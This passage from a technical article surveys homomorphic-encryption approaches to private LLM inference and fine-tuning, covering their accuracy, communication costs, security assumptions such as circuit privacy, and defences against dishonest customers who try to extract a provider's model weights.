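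Accuracy is less of a problem than speed. Yu, Soto and colleagues found that their approximations left Llama-3-8B's perplexity unchanged at 8.83. Yu, Ding and colleagues measured an average increase of 1.6% with their own method and 30% with an older one, PEGASUS. These tests used the approximated functions on unencrypted data, which is much faster. Accuracy still depends heavily on the approximation. *MOAI* reports negligible accuracy loss on Llama-3-8B, but Yu, Ding and colleagues found that its softmax failed over the range of values they observed in that model.

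Small errors can also change individual words in the output. Kanpak and Unat tested nanoGPT, a very small model, with prompts of different lengths. With a 48-token prompt, the encrypted version chose a different first token from the unencrypted model because its approximations were too imprecise to separate two close scores.

Many systems also restrict what customers can encrypt or which models they can use. According to Al Badawi and colleagues, only 20% of the implementations run an unmodified standard model and encrypt the whole prompt. Park and colleagues' approach suits a long public document followed by a short confidential question. But in personalization, the confidential part is usually the customer's stored documents and preferences, which can be much longer than the question.

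### Leaving the non-linear steps to the customer

A system can avoid most of the compute-heavy approximations by sending intermediate results to the customer. In software from the encryption company Zama, the server performs the linear steps on encrypted data. The customer decrypts the results, runs attention and the activation functions on its own computer, and encrypts the values again for the next linear step.

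This requires a lot of communication. Zama puts the traffic at about 18 MB per token for one model and 2.2 MB for another. At the higher rate, a 500-token answer would take about 9 GB.

*CipherGenome* (2026), a system for analysing DNA, divides the work in a similar way. It processed 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds in a test that ran the customer's and the server's programs on the same two H100 GPUs. The programs exchange 8.94 MB per token, or about 9.2 GB in total. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would alone take about 73 seconds.

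The method does not keep a closed base model secret from a determined customer. The customer sees the input and output of each linear step, and enough of these pairs determine the weight matrix completely. Zama nonetheless lists the protection of intellectual property among the method's advantages, since sensitive parts of the model stay on the server.

### Fine-tuning on encrypted data

The same division of labour works for training. In 2025, researchers demonstrated private LoRA fine-tuning of an open-source model, Llama 3.2 1B, with homomorphic encryption. The server holds the base weights, and the customer keeps its training data and the adapter. At each linear step, the customer sends an encrypted input, and the server multiplies it by the base weights. The customer decrypts the result, adds the adapter's contribution and computes the non-linear steps. The backward pass works the same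 way, with the server multiplying encrypted gradients by the base weights, and the customer updates the adapter locally.

The data and the adapter stay hidden from the server, and the customer does not need a computer large enough to hold the base model. But as with inference, the customer sees the outputs of individual layers, which is harmless if the base model is open but would expose a secret one.

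Training also multiplies the traffic. If a customer trains on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, one forward pass through the data would exchange between 1.1 and 9 terabytes at Zama's rates for inference, not counting gradients.

In *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025), the user runs an open base model, while the server keeps a secret adapter and applies it to encrypted values. The system takes 1.61 seconds to produce a token, partly because only the small adapter requires encrypted computation. This design would suit a company whose valuable work is in the adapter, but it cannot protect a secret base model because the user has to hold the base.

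| Arrangement | Who holds the base | Who holds the adapter | Suitable for a secret base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tunes with the server's help | Server | Customer | No, because the customer sees each layer's output |
| Server applies a secret adapter | User | Server | No, because the user has the base |
| Server does all the training on encrypted data | Server | Server, in encrypted form | Yes, if the customer sees no intermediate results |

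The last arrangement would suit a provider with a closed model, but it is far too slow. You and colleagues' 21.6 seconds per prompt is the fastest time in the table above. At that speed, one forward pass over 100,000 short examples would take:

100,000 × 21.6 seconds = 2,160,000 seconds, or 25 days on eight GPUs

Training also requires a backward pass, which usually takes more computation than the forward pass. The adapter is encrypted too, because it depends on the customer's data. Research on training entirely under encryption still uses much simpler models, such as the basic neural networks in *Silenzio* (2025).

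Running an adapter that the customer has already trained elsewhere would be easier. The customer could send it encrypted, and the provider could use it alongside readable base weights. For the matrix in the earlier LoRA example, the adapter has 0.4% as many numbers as the base. Even if each encrypted multiplication took 15 times as long, the adapter would add only about 6% to the multiplication time, plus the time for any extra bootstraps. Running the base on encrypted data would still take most of the time.

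### What the encryption assumes

Homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of Learning with Errors, the problem of finding a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Designers choose the size of the numbers so that the best known attack would need about 2^128 operations. Bootstrapping requires the customer to publish its key encrypted under itself, and the further assumption that nobody can exploit this is called circular security. A known attack can recover the key from approximate schemes such as CKKS if the customer shares decrypted results with the server. Kanpak and Unat's design avoids this attack because the customer sends nothing back.

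These assumptions protect the customer's data from the server, but they do not guarantee that the encrypted answer hides the provider's weights from the customer. Hiding the weights requires **circuit privacy**, which means the customer learns nothing about the calculation beyond its result.

In the homomorphic example, the error in the result reveals the provider's weight. The customer's original error was 2 and the error after decryption was 14, so dividing 14 by 2 gives the weight, 7. With a single multiplication, the answer also reveals the weight, since 42 ÷ 6 = 7. In a real model, an answer combines many weights, and the leftover error could contain information that the answer does not. The provider can hide the leftover error by adding a much larger random error before returning the result, but this requires larger ciphertexts.

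Yu, Soto and colleagues aim to protect both the weights and the customer's input, and state that their method's security depends on that of CKKS. Protecting the weights also requires circuit privacy. Kanpak and Unat's security argument covers only what the server can learn about the customer. A provider with a valuable base model would need a separate argument about what the customer can learn about the weights.

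### Dishonest customers

Most of these systems also assume that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This assumption is risky for a provider with many customers. Jayashankar and colleagues also point out that encryption does not prove that the server ran the right model, so a customer still needs an audit like the one described earlier.

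*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) examines dishonest customers. Several earlier two-party protocols split the values passed between a model's layers into shares, and they protected the provider's weights only if the customer used its shares correctly. A customer that broke the rules could learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's answers.

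Muse's defence makes the customer prove that it is using the right shares. After the preparation phase, answering a query took 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in a comparable protocol without the defence and needed 1.4 times as much communication. Most of the overhead came from the preparation phase. A year later, *SIMC* (2022) achieved the same protection up to 11.4 times faster overall, with 23 to 29 times less communication. *Fusion* (2022) addresses dishonest servers rather than dishonest customers. Muse and SIMC were tested on fairly small image-recognition networks, so their results do not show how much time and communication the same protection would need for a large language model.

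Fully homomorphic systems largely avoid this attack, because the customer takes no part in the calculation between layers. Text generation can bring part of the problem back. If the customer chooses each token, it receives the model's scores for every possible next token, the kind of output Carlini and colleagues used to recover a model's final layer. The customer also encrypts the chosen token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), which comes from a table that is part of the base weights.

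Kanpak and Unat's server does not send the customer the scores or the table. In their measurements, letting the customer choose the token would save only 2.2% of the server's time, so a provider with secret weights has little reason to allow it. The customer can still copy the model's behaviour from its answers, and the provider would find this harder to detect because it could not read the prompts or the answers.
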